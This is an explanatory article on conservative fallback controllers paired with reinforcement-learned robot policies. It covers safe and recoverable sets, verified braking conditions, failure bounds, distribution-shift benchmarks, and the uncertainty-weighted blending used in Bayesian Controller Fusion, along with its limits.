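# Conservative fallback controllers for robots trained by reinforcement learning

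## Learned policies, hand-designed controllers and bounded failure

A conservative fallback controller is a simple, cautious control program that engineers install on a robot alongside a controller the robot has learned by trial and error. The learned controller, or *task policy*, does the robot's job, often faster and more smoothly than a hand-written program in situations it has practised. In unfamiliar situations it can act erratically, and the fallback controller is meant to take over. A mistake while the fallback is in control should delay the robot or leave its task unfinished, but should not cause it to hit anyone.

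Engineers use a cautious controller in four ways. It can guide training by steering the robot towards useful behaviour while the task policy is still close to random. It can share control with the finished policy, as in Bayesian Controller Fusion, which weights the two according to their uncertainty. It can take full control when a check fails, as in the Simplex architecture, a software design from the 1990s. It can also limit damage once failure is certain, for instance by making a toppling robot fall less destructively. A controller that guides or shares control is called a *control prior*, while one that takes over is called a *fallback controller* or, in many papers, a backup policy. The same code can serve as both.

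### A robot learns to cross an office

In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot to drive to a goal while avoiding obstacles, then had it cross a cluttered office. Their robot is a useful example for introducing the vocabulary.

At each time step the robot receives a *state*, a list of numbers that describes its situation. Here the list has 19 numbers: fifteen distances from a laser scanner that covers the half-circle ahead, two numbers that locate the goal relative to the robot, and the forward speed and turning rate of the robot's previous command. The *action* is the next command, also a forward speed and a turning rate, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A *policy* is any rule that turns states into actions. Here the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights.

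*Reward* is the score that training tries to raise. The robot earns 1 for every step it spends within a set distance of the goal and 0 for every other step, in runs of up to 500 steps. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now, and a policy that arrives early scores higher. Reinforcement learning consists of trying actions, recording the rewards and adjusting the weights so that actions with higher discounted totals become more likely. Nobody tells the robot how to steer. The reward does not include a penalty for collisions either, so a crash costs the robot only the points it would have earned by arriving. (Control engineers usually describe the same kind of problem with a cost to minimise in place of a reward to maximise, a difference in sign that Brunke, Greeff and colleagues explain in *Safe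 Learning in Robotics* (2021).)

Early in training, the policy's actions are nearly random and can damage the robot and nearby furniture. Rana and colleagues therefore trained the policy in a simulator, in five arenas with different obstacle layouts, and moved it to the real robot without further training. On its own, the policy crashed on both of their office routes, after reversing erratically in places that looked little like the arenas.

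### Controllers written by hand

Engineers designed controllers that could drive robots across offices long before any robot learned to do it. A *feedback controller* measures an error, the gap between the robot's current condition and the desired one, and issues a command that shrinks it. In the simplest version, the command is the error multiplied by a fixed number, so the further left the goal is, the harder the robot turns left. A *state machine* has a few modes and explicit rules for switching between them. An office robot might drive towards its goal, stop when something appears half a metre ahead, wait ten seconds, then back up and try another route.

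Rana and colleagues used an artificial potential field controller. The designer assigns every position a height that falls towards the goal and rises steeply near obstacles, and the robot heads downhill. A feedback rule then converts that direction into a speed and a turning rate. Like a learned policy, all these hand-designed controllers take in a state and return an action, so a robot can switch between the two kinds or combine their actions.

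An engineer can read such a controller's rule and work out what it will do in a corridor the robot has never visited, but the controller is clumsy. A potential field can trap the robot in a local minimum before it reaches its goal, and in narrow passages the robot tends to swing from side to side, as Derajić notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). Both faults appeared in Rana and colleagues' tests. Their hand-designed controller finished both office routes without a collision, but took 274 seconds to cover one of about 42 metres. With the learned policy sharing control, the robot covered nearly the same distance in 135 seconds.

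### Caution is an assumption

Writing a controller by hand does not make it safe. Rana and colleagues present the caution of their control priors as an assumption, writing that "we make the assumption that these controllers are risk-averse" because the priors are deterministic and have a known derivation. A deterministic controller is predictable, but it can still crash. One of their experiments uses a feedback rule that heads straight for the goal and cannot avoid obstacles. It still helped the policy learn, but they judged it unsuitable for safely training a real robot.

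They calibrated the potential-field controller and added scripted conditions to prevent failures, and it worked in the office. But two routes are limited evidence, and Derajić raises a more basic objection to all controllers of this kind, which is that choosing a direction from distances alone ignores whether the robot can still brake or turn in time. This hardly matters at very low speeds, but at higher speeds it can determine whether the fallback works at all.

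### The safe set and the recoverable set

The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule. For the office robot, that means every combination of position and speed in which it isn't touching anything.

Derajić considers a robot driving straight at a wall. At speed v and maximum braking b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre. If the robot is 40 centimetres away, it is in the safe set because it is touching nothing, but it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second even under full braking. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so at 2 metres per second the robot can no longer avoid the wall once it is less than 2 metres away.

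A fallback controller therefore needs a smaller set to work with. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the *recoverable set* of a given controller as

R = { x : φₜ(x) ∈ C for all t from 0 to T, and φ_T(x) ∈ S₀ }.

Here C is the safe set, S₀ is a resting region inside it, and φₜ(x) is the robot's state after the fallback controller has run for t seconds from state x. The fallback must bring the robot to rest within a fixed time T without breaking a safety rule on the way. Kim and colleagues also require it to keep the robot in the resting region afterwards.

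The recoverable set belongs to a particular controller as much as to the robot. Take a fallback that brakes at only half strength, to protect a tray of glasses. From 1 metre per second it needs a full metre. At 70 centimetres from the wall the robot could still stop, but this fallback will not stop it. (Derajić reserves the term "safe set" for states from which at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision for good, so the same words cover less there than they do here.)

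*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the standard rule for a *safety filter*, a component that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter allows an action if it leads to a state in the recoverable set, and otherwise applies the fallback. If the filter waited until the robot reached the edge of the safe set, the fallback would be too late to prevent a crash.

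The resting region must also be chosen carefully. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone at zero altitude and zero velocity with all commands at zero. A landed drone stays where it is with its motors off, but turning them off ten metres up would drop the drone on anyone below.

### What it takes to prove caution

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, went beyond assuming caution. With a theorem prover, software for building machine-checked proofs, they showed that a broad class of driving controllers never hits a stationary object. The robot may always brake. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

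v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The first term is the braking distance. The second covers a robot that accelerates flat out for one whole control cycle before it can react, together with the extra braking this makes necessary. With A and b both at 1 metre per second squared and a cycle of 0.05 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.61 metres.

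The condition is much stricter when people are walking around. If obstacles can move at up to 1 metre per second, the corresponding formula requires a distance of about 1.7 metres for the same robot. In a doorway that leaves 25 centimetres of clearance, the robot's permitted speed falls from 0.61 to 0.12 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues also list a configuration, with a slower control cycle and obstacles moving at up to 2 metres per second, in which the permitted speed is zero and the robot cannot go through the door at all.

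These proofs concern a model, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a wet floor reduces braking below the assumed b. The guarantee is also limited when obstacles move. Passive safety, as Mitsch and colleagues define it, requires only that the robot be stationary in any collision, so it could stop in front of a trolley that has no room to swerve. They also prove a stronger version in which the robot leaves others enough space to stop, but this requires the designer to know how hard those others can brake and how quickly they react.

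### Three meanings of bounded failure

In a paper, a bound on a robot's failures can apply to their probability, to an accumulated cost or to the harm they do, and a robot can stay within one of these limits while far exceeding another.

A probabilistic constraint caps the chance that the robot leaves the safe set. For the office robot, this might mean a collision on at most one trip in a hundred. Brunke and colleagues instead state their constraint for each time step, so the chance of a violation can be much higher over a whole trip. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, a 500-step trip has a 39% chance of at least one violation.

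With a cost budget, the designer instead assigns a cost to each undesirable step and caps the total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. The office robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends touching furniture, with a budget of 5 per trip. Often the cap applies only to the average over many trips, which can hide a serious failure. Ninety-nine clean trips and one with 400 steps of scraping along a filing cabinet average 4 per trip, which is within budget. Brunke and colleagues therefore place average-cost limits in the weakest of their three safety levels, below probabilistic and hard constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter variant that would rule out the filing cabinet trip,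 because the total must stay under the cap with probability 1.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a cost budget does limit the probability of leaving the safe set if the cost of each step is set correctly. Suppose a trip has 500 steps and the target is 1%. Dividing 0.01 by 500 gives 0.00002, so each unsafe step is assigned a cost of 1 − 0.00002 and each safe step a cost of −0.00002. The total cost of a trip is then the number of unsafe steps minus 0.01. If the average total is at most zero, the average number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01. The chance of having any unsafe step cannot be larger than that average, so at most 1% of trips leave the safe set. Discounting loosens this limit slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

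The converse does not hold, because a robot can meet the probability limit and still exceed the budget. A robot that gets wedged against a cabinet for 100 steps on 1% of its trips meets the limit exactly, but it averages one unsafe step per trip, a hundred times the budget.

A limit on harm applies after something has gone wrong. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. At the top speed, a 60-kilogram robot striking the chest of a dummy the size of a small child gave an estimated 32% chance of serious chest injury. They found no significant risk of this injury at the two lower speeds. A speed limit on the office robot therefore limits harm. A soft cover does too, since a rubber surface cut peak head acceleration by up to 82% in their simulations.

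Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that either measure can bring the risk of injury from the impact below 5%. This understates the risk in their own data, where the adult dummy's estimated risk of a broken shin was 7.7% even at 1.0 metre per second. The relevant speed is also the speed at which the robot and person approach each other, so the robot has to move more slowly to stay within the limit when a child is walking towards it. A collision can also knock someone over. Serious head injury from hitting the floor was likely in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, and they found this danger at low speeds as well as high ones.

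## Why a learned policy cannot be relied on in every state

### Too many states to practise

The office robot's state consists of 19 numbers. If an engineer divided the range of each number into ten bins to check the policy's action in every situation, there would be 10¹⁹ cells, and a computer checking a million cells a second would need about 317,000 years. Training reaches only a tiny fraction of them. In one simulated experiment, Rana and colleagues trained their robot in a single arena for 390,000 steps. Even if every step had landed in a new cell, the robot would have visited about one cell in 26 trillion.

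Ten bins are also too coarse. If the laser scanner measures up to 5 metres, each bin is half a metre wide, and a robot 10 centimetres from a wall shares a cell with one 45 centimetres away. A robot moving at half a metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so the closer robot will crash while the farther one can still stop. Halving the width of every bin would multiply the number of cells by 2¹⁹, or roughly half a million.

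Most of these cells never occur, so the arithmetic is weaker evidence than it seems. In a straight, empty corridor, all fifteen laser distances follow from the corridor's width, the robot's position across it and the robot's heading. Dividing each of those three numbers into ten bins gives 1,000 cells, and a training run can visit all of them many times. Neural networks also interpolate. A small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output, so practice in one cell carries over to its neighbours. Rana and colleagues' policy clearly did this, because a policy that had only memorised cells would have done far worse in an environment it had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reaching the goal by a short path, their policy scored 0.958 in its training environment and 0.780 in an unseen simulated one.

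The coverage argument rules out verifying a policy state by state. Outside the states it has practised, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalises, and an engineer cannot work that out from the weights the way she could from a potential field's rule. The network returns a speed and a turning rate for any 19 numbers, even meaningless ones. Whether this causes trouble in practice depends on how often a robot leaves familiar states and what it does there.

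### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of states a policy met in training and the mix it meets in use. A policy trained in a simulator faces this shift as soon as it runs on a real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace the sim-to-real gap to many omissions in simulators. Simulators rarely model the battery, though a drop in voltage lowers the torque that the motors can produce. They often treat motors as responding instantly. They tend to add sensor noise with a fixed spread, while real sensor errors vary with temperature, motion and the surface in view, and persist from one reading to the next. Parts also wear, so a robot that initially matched its simulator may not match it months later.

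Training can make these mismatches worse, because a policy may learn to exploit them. If simulated tyres never slip, the policy can learn to take corners at speeds that would make real tyres slip. Safety measures can add to the mismatch. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of virtual walls, software limits on where a robot may go, which are common on real robots and usually missing from simulators. A policy that was never halted by a virtual wall in training may react badly to one.

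An accurate simulator would not remove the problem, because the robot's surroundings change too, as they did when the office robot's policy was used outside its training arenas. Sensor readings can also be wrong. A laser beam may pass through a glass door, so that the sensor measures the distance to the wall behind it. The policy then receives fifteen plausible numbers that indicate a clear path where the door is.

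Small errors can carry a robot into unfamiliar states even when its surroundings have not changed. For example, a policy might steer slightly too far left in a corridor. Near the middle, where the robot practised most, its next command corrects the error. But a competent policy rarely drives close to walls, so the later stages of training include few examples of steering away from them. If the robot does drift close to a wall, its next command is more likely to be wrong as well.

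The damage from an error depends mostly on whether the robot recovers. On a trip of 500 steps with a 0.1% chance of an error at each step, a robot that always recovers by the next step spends an average of half a step in error. If the first error strands it in states it cannot handle, the average is 107 steps, or 368 on a trip twice as long. Tests that return the robot to a clean starting position after every attempt largely hide this difference. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a harsher test in which a robot repeats the same task for an hour, and people step in only when it exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it.

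### What testing can establish

Testing a robot repeatedly without seeing a failure proves little about its reliability. If the robot fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8%.

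Medicine has long recognized that a record without failures does not show that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applies this to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

Suppose the office robot must fail less than once in 10,000 hours, and each hour counts as one trial. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000 hours without a failure. One robot running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and ten robots would need about four months. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours. For deaths and injuries in cars, Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that the test would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and they concluded that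 test-driving alone could not supply the evidence.

Thirty thousand hours of testing is expensive but possible. The more serious weakness is that the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the office floor was wet for 1% of the time, the robot ran for 300 hours on wet floors without a failure, so the bound for wet floors alone is 3/300, or one failure in 100 hours. If the robot moves to a building where the floor is always wet, its record no longer rules out a failure rate a hundred times the target. For a condition that never came up, such as a glass door, the record gives no bound. Retraining the policy has a similar effect, because the test hours were run with the old weights.

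The trials must also be independent. Ten robots that run the same policy past the same window encounter the same low sun in the same week, so they provide less than ten times the evidence of one.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, repeat the test under changed conditions. They add noise to a simulated policy's sensor readings and commands, run a batch of episodes at each noise level, and approve only the levels at which the upper bound on the failure rate stays below a chosen limit. An episode counts as a failure if the robot exceeds its safety budget or doesn't finish the task, so a policy cannot pass by stopping early. They start each episode from a fresh random state to keep the trials independent. The procedure is sensible, but nobody can reset a real office so cleanly, and the approval covers only the disturbances that the testers thought to add.

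Engineers can also look for failures deliberately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes programs that search a simulator for the disturbances most likely to make a robot fail. It also describes a sampling method that produces failures more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Both approaches need far fewer trials than random testing, but their results depend on the simulator's physics and its model of what can go wrong, so the gaps that Aljalbout and colleagues list affect them too.

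### How recent policies cope with changed conditions

The most detailed recent measurements are of *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Most of these models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so the measurements are imperfect evidence about reinforcement learning. But the models are trained on far more varied data than the office robot, so their failures are harder to blame on a narrow training set.

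In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. They changed one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of image noise. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

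| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |

The starting-pose column matters most here, because an arm that has drifted off course is in much the same situation as one that starts in an unusual pose. The highest score in that column among the ten models was UniVLA's 50.3%. RIPT-VLA's training included reinforcement learning, but its scores are almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, so the reinforcement learning did not make it noticeably more robust.

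Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some are large. One doubles the camera's distance from the scene, though a factory can prevent this by bolting the camera in place. A failure to follow changed instructions is harder to excuse. When the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task, so a robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong job. Conditions in real buildings also rarely change one at a time. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

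With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene and left the one on the arm's wrist, three models still succeeded on 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. The second camera helped, but the models still failed often enough that a robot using them would need a fallback controller.

Later benchmarks make the training set easier to control. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained seven policies on the same 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks, then tested them on tasks that differed in a known way. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded on 62.8% of attempts at familiar tasks, 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects and 26.4% with kinds of object absent from the training set. In a two-arm version of the benchmark, its success rate fell from 68.7% on familiar tasks to 18.6% with new kinds of object.

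These poor scores come from simulations, but there is some evidence that simulated performance predicts performance on real robots. *Colosseum V2* (Sukhatme and Singh, 2026), a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks, reports strong correlations between simulated and real-world results, and the ranking of methods in MESA broadly agrees with one from real robots.

Tests on real arms are smaller and involve milder changes. *WLA³* (2026) reports tests of six tasks on an AgiBot G1 robot with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The new model succeeded on 81.9% of attempts on average, compared with about 66% for π0.5. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes a test of a policy trained on 50 real demonstrations. The test used a different tablecloth and background, objects scattered over a 30-centimetre square, and light from one side at 560 lux, compared with 980 lux in the demonstrations.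 Under such changes, near misses in the last phase of a task can become the main kind of failure. An error that does little harm when a plug stops just short of its socket might be serious beside someone's hand.

All these benchmarks count whether the robot finished its task, so a score of 6.6% does not show how many of the failed attempts ended in a harmless stall and how many in a collision. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that high scores do not establish that a system fails safely when conditions shift.

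### How far broader training helps

Roboticists can address much of this by training policies on the variation in advance. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting from one training episode to the next. The policy has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range, and the real robot then resembles one more draw. The simulator need not be perfect, because a policy can transfer successfully if it tolerates the remaining differences, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. They credit training in simulation, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, for four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing. Learned policies can therefore work outside the simulator, even on fast, unstable machines.

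Larger and more varied datasets help too. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied trajectories, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. On one benchmark, it beat the strongest earlier model by 6.0 percentage points with unfamiliar kinds of object and by 15.2 with unfamiliar textures. Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 80.03% of the benchmark's 10,030 task variants without extra training on them, compared with 96.75% on the unchanged tasks.

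Broad knowledge of objects seems to remove the drop in success on tasks with new kinds of object. Wilcox and colleagues let the language model GPT-6.1-Sol operate the two arms through movement commands, with no training on their tasks. It succeeded on 41.2% of the tasks that were familiar to the other models and on 52.4% of those with new kinds of object. But this knowledge did not make the model skilled, and it succeeded on only 26.5% of tasks that required passing an object from one arm to the other.

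A robot can also adapt while it works, for example by estimating its payload or the floor's grip from its recent motion and adjusting its commands. This covers changes that nobody could have measured beforehand. But Brunke and colleagues note that classical adaptive control needs to know the mathematical form of the uncertainty in advance, tends to overfit to the latest observations and may never converge on the true values. The robot also needs some experience of a change before it can adapt, so if it learns that a floor is wet by skidding, it may hit a person before it adjusts.

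All of this widens the set of conditions that a policy handles, so benchmark failures from 2025 are not necessarily permanent. But the gains are uneven. The retraining that added 37 points for a moved camera added fewer than 9 for a changed starting pose, from 21.7% to 30.3%, probably because moving the camera leaves the correct motion unchanged, while a new starting pose requires a different one. A later method that describes motions relative to the scene, in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), reached 66.0% with changed starting poses, which means about one attempt in three still failed.

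Training can miss rare states, whether it uses simulation or recorded data. Domain randomisation can cover rare combinations of the quantities it varies. If three independent quantities each take an extreme value in 5% of episodes, all three coincide on average once in 8,000 episodes, which a simulator can run quickly. But domain randomisation cannot cover a quantity that the designer left out. Recorded data contains events that no designer would have thought of, but only about as often as they happen, so an event that occurs once in a million hours will probably be missing from 100,000 hours of recordings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars, where more data did not by itself produce reliability in rare situations.

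Today's benchmarks also cannot distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails rarely. When a policy has no failures in n random trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If a future model succeeded on all 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus, it could therefore still fail once in about 3,300 attempts, even if the variants were a random sample of what the robot will meet, which they are not. A robot that makes one attempt a minute would make that many in about 56 hours.

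## Blending the two controllers according to uncertainty

Testing cannot reveal every state in which a task policy will fail, so a designer who pairs the policy with a control prior needs a rule for combining them as the robot moves. Bayesian Controller Fusion treats each controller's command as an estimate with an error bar and averages the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller error bar. Several earlier, simpler combinations speed up learning, but most leave the robot with little protection after training.

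### Corrections, penalties and gates

In *residual reinforcement learning*, the robot executes the sum of the prior's command and a learned correction. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), engineers have added learned corrections to fixed controllers since 1988. Two groups applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018), a real arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks. The hand-designed controller succeeded on all 20 attempts when the standing blocks were straight, but on only 2 of 20 when they sat at an angle. Adding a correction learned in under three hours raised that to 15 of 20. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) sets the correction to zero at the start, so the robot begins training with exactly the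 prior's behaviour.

The learned correction stays on after training, even in unfamiliar states. In *Residual Reactive Navigation* (Rana, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), the prior controller could set a forward speed from 0 to 1 metre per second, and the correction could add between −1 and 1, enough to turn a stop into full speed. The robot therefore dropped the correction at random, more often when the policy was uncertain. In an unseen simulated environment, it reached the goal on 93.3% of trials with this rule, 86.7% with the correction always on and 80.0% with the prior alone. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so there may have been only 15 trials per method, in which case the rule added one success.

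A designer can also cap the size of the correction, as in the Policy Decorator method that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes. With a cap of 0.1, the command stays within 0.1 of the prior's, but the robot cannot learn anything that requires a bigger change. Later work, which *Res-HIL* (2026) reviews, often replaces the prior with a policy learned from demonstrations. In that case, even a capped correction does not keep the robot close to a cautious controller. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses the uncertainty of the underlying policy to decide when to apply the correction.

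Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy deviates from the prior. The penalty affects only training, so afterwards the robot runs the policy alone, and nothing steers it back towards the prior in states that training never reached.

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the prior in the finished controller by averaging the two commands:

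u = (u_policy + λ u_prior) / (1 + λ).

This weighted average minimises the squared distance from the policy's command plus λ times the squared distance from the prior's. The robot raises λ, up to a fixed maximum, when the policy has just predicted its rewards badly. If the prior is a robust controller with proven stability, the combination approximately preserves that stability throughout learning, which most blending methods cannot guarantee.

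*Multiplicative Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2020), the direct predecessor of Bayesian Controller Fusion, uses a gate during training. The gate gives the prior full control at first, then shifts control to the policy on a schedule that depends only on the number of training steps. After the schedule ends, the prior no longer protects the robot during training, however unfamiliar the state. At deployment, the method removes the gate and weights the controllers by uncertainty, so a trained robot has much the same protection as under the later method. The main advance in Bayesian Controller Fusion was to use the uncertainty weighting in training too.

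### Two commands with error bars

Rana and colleagues train ten policies for Bayesian Controller Fusion, each starting from different random weights and learning from its own random samples of a shared pool of experience. The policies tend to propose similar commands in well-practised states, but training has not forced their commands to match in unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement therefore gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though this estimate can be wrong.

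Each policy produces a bell curve over commands, with a mean μ_m and a standard deviation σ_m that makes the robot try slightly different actions as it learns. The ten curves are then summarised by one, with

μ_π = the average of the ten means,

σ_π² = the average of the ten variances σ_m² + the variance of the ten means.

Suppose five policies propose 0.7 and five propose 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined mean is 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.01 + 0.01, so σ_π is about 0.14. If five propose −1 and five propose 1, the mean is 0 and σ_π is slightly over 1.

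Only the variance of the means reflects disagreement. The average of the σ_m² is randomness that each policy keeps for exploration, and the 2020 method left it out. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, explain that they included it so that the robot keeps trying alternatives after the ten policies converge. This is a good reason during training, but on a finished robot the term can make σ_π large for reasons unrelated to inexperience.

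The prior is deterministic, so its commands have no spread for a given state. Rana and colleagues created one by adding random noise to the laser readings, matched to the noise of the real sensor, and running the prior on many noisy copies of the same state. The mean and standard deviation of the resulting commands are μ_ψ and σ_ψ. The noise barely changed their priors' commands, so σ_ψ would have been almost zero and the blended controller would have followed the prior every time. They therefore set a minimum, σ_d, and used the larger of σ_ψ and σ_d.

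In practice, σ_ψ usually equaled the floor, a constant that the designers chose. Even without the floor, this calculation would measure how much sensor noise changes the prior's command, not how likely the command is to be wrong. If the laser misses a glass door, for example, every noisy copy of the scan shows the same clear path, so σ_ψ stays small even though the door blocks the way.

### Deriving the fused command

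The derivation makes two assumptions. Before either controller is consulted, every action is equally plausible, and the two controllers' errors are independent. Bayes' rule then gives each action a a probability proportional to the product of the two bell curves:

exp(−(a − μ_π)² / 2σ_π²) × exp(−(a − μ_ψ)² / 2σ_ψ²).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in a, so the product is another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope of the exponent is zero:

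(μ_π − a)/σ_π² + (μ_ψ − a)/σ_ψ² = 0.

Solving for a gives the fused mean,

μ_φ = (μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_π² + σ_ψ²).

The coefficient of a² gives the fused variance, because 1/σ_φ² = 1/σ_π² + 1/σ_ψ², or

σ_φ² = σ_π² σ_ψ² / (σ_π² + σ_ψ²).

The blend weights each controller's mean by the other's variance, so the more certain controller has more influence. The robot then samples its command from the combined distribution.

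Suppose the command is a forward speed, where 1 is the office robot's stated maximum of 0.25 metres per second. The policy's mean is 0.8, the prior's mean is −0.2 (backing away slowly), and σ_ψ is 0.5.

| σ_π | Prior's weight | Fused mean | Fused standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 94% | −0.14 | 0.49 |

When σ_π is 0.1, the robot drives almost as fast as the policy proposes. When σ_π is 1, the average command is to stand still, which neither controller proposed. About a third of the commands differ from that average by more than 0.11 metres per second, but the robot receives 100 commands a second, so most of this randomness cancels out.

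The independence assumption is doubtful. Both controllers read the same laser, and the prior steered the robot while the policy was learning, so they can easily make the same mistake. The formula then counts one piece of evidence twice and makes the fused standard deviation too small. The fused variance also ignores how far apart the two means are. If both controllers had proposed 0.8, the standard deviations in the table would not change.

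### The prior never has full control

The prior's weight, σ_π²/(σ_π² + σ_ψ²), is below 1 for any finite σ_π because the floor keeps σ_ψ above zero. With σ_ψ at 0.5, a weight of 99% requires a σ_π of about 5, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1.

Disagreement between the policies alone cannot produce a value that high. If all ten means lie between −1 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 1, which occurs when five are at −1 and five are at 1. The prior's weight therefore cannot exceed 80% unless the policies' exploration noise raises σ_π further.

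When a robot is near a wall, its prior might command a stop (0) while the policy commands full speed (1). With 80% of the weight on the prior, the fused mean is 0.2, and the robot moves forward at 5 centimetres per second. If neither command changes, it covers half a metre in ten seconds. A prior that can only stop cannot compensate for this, but a potential field would push back harder as the wall got closer, and a prior command of −0.25 would cancel the policy's.

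Blending therefore sets no hard limit on the probability of a collision, the total time the robot spends in unsafe states, or the harm it causes. A separate speed cap can limit the harm.

Full handover removes the policy's leftover influence, but the abrupt switch can make control signals noisy. Rana and colleagues chose blending partly because their 2019 method had this problem. A smooth average suits a robot that receives a new command every hundredth of a second.

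### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead of the robot. The policy steers left with a command of 0.8, the prior steers right with −0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Either turn would clear the pillar. The fused command has a mean of 0, which drives the robot straight at the pillar, and a standard deviation of 0.35, which is lower than that of either turn.

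This happens because the blend multiplies the two curves. At 0, each controller's curve is 28% as high as at its peak, so the product is about 0.08. At 0.8, the policy's curve is at its peak, but the prior's is so low that the product is only about 0.006. Multiplying therefore favors an action where both curves have moderate values over one where either curve is close to zero.

Averaging two safe commands is harmless whenever every command between them is also safe. For example, if braking at 60% and at 100% of full force would both stop the robot in time, so would braking at 80%. When the robot steers around a pillar, however, the commands between the two safe ranges cause a collision. The problem also requires the two error bars to be similar in size. If σ_π were 0.1 in this example, the fused command would be 0.74 and the robot would turn left.

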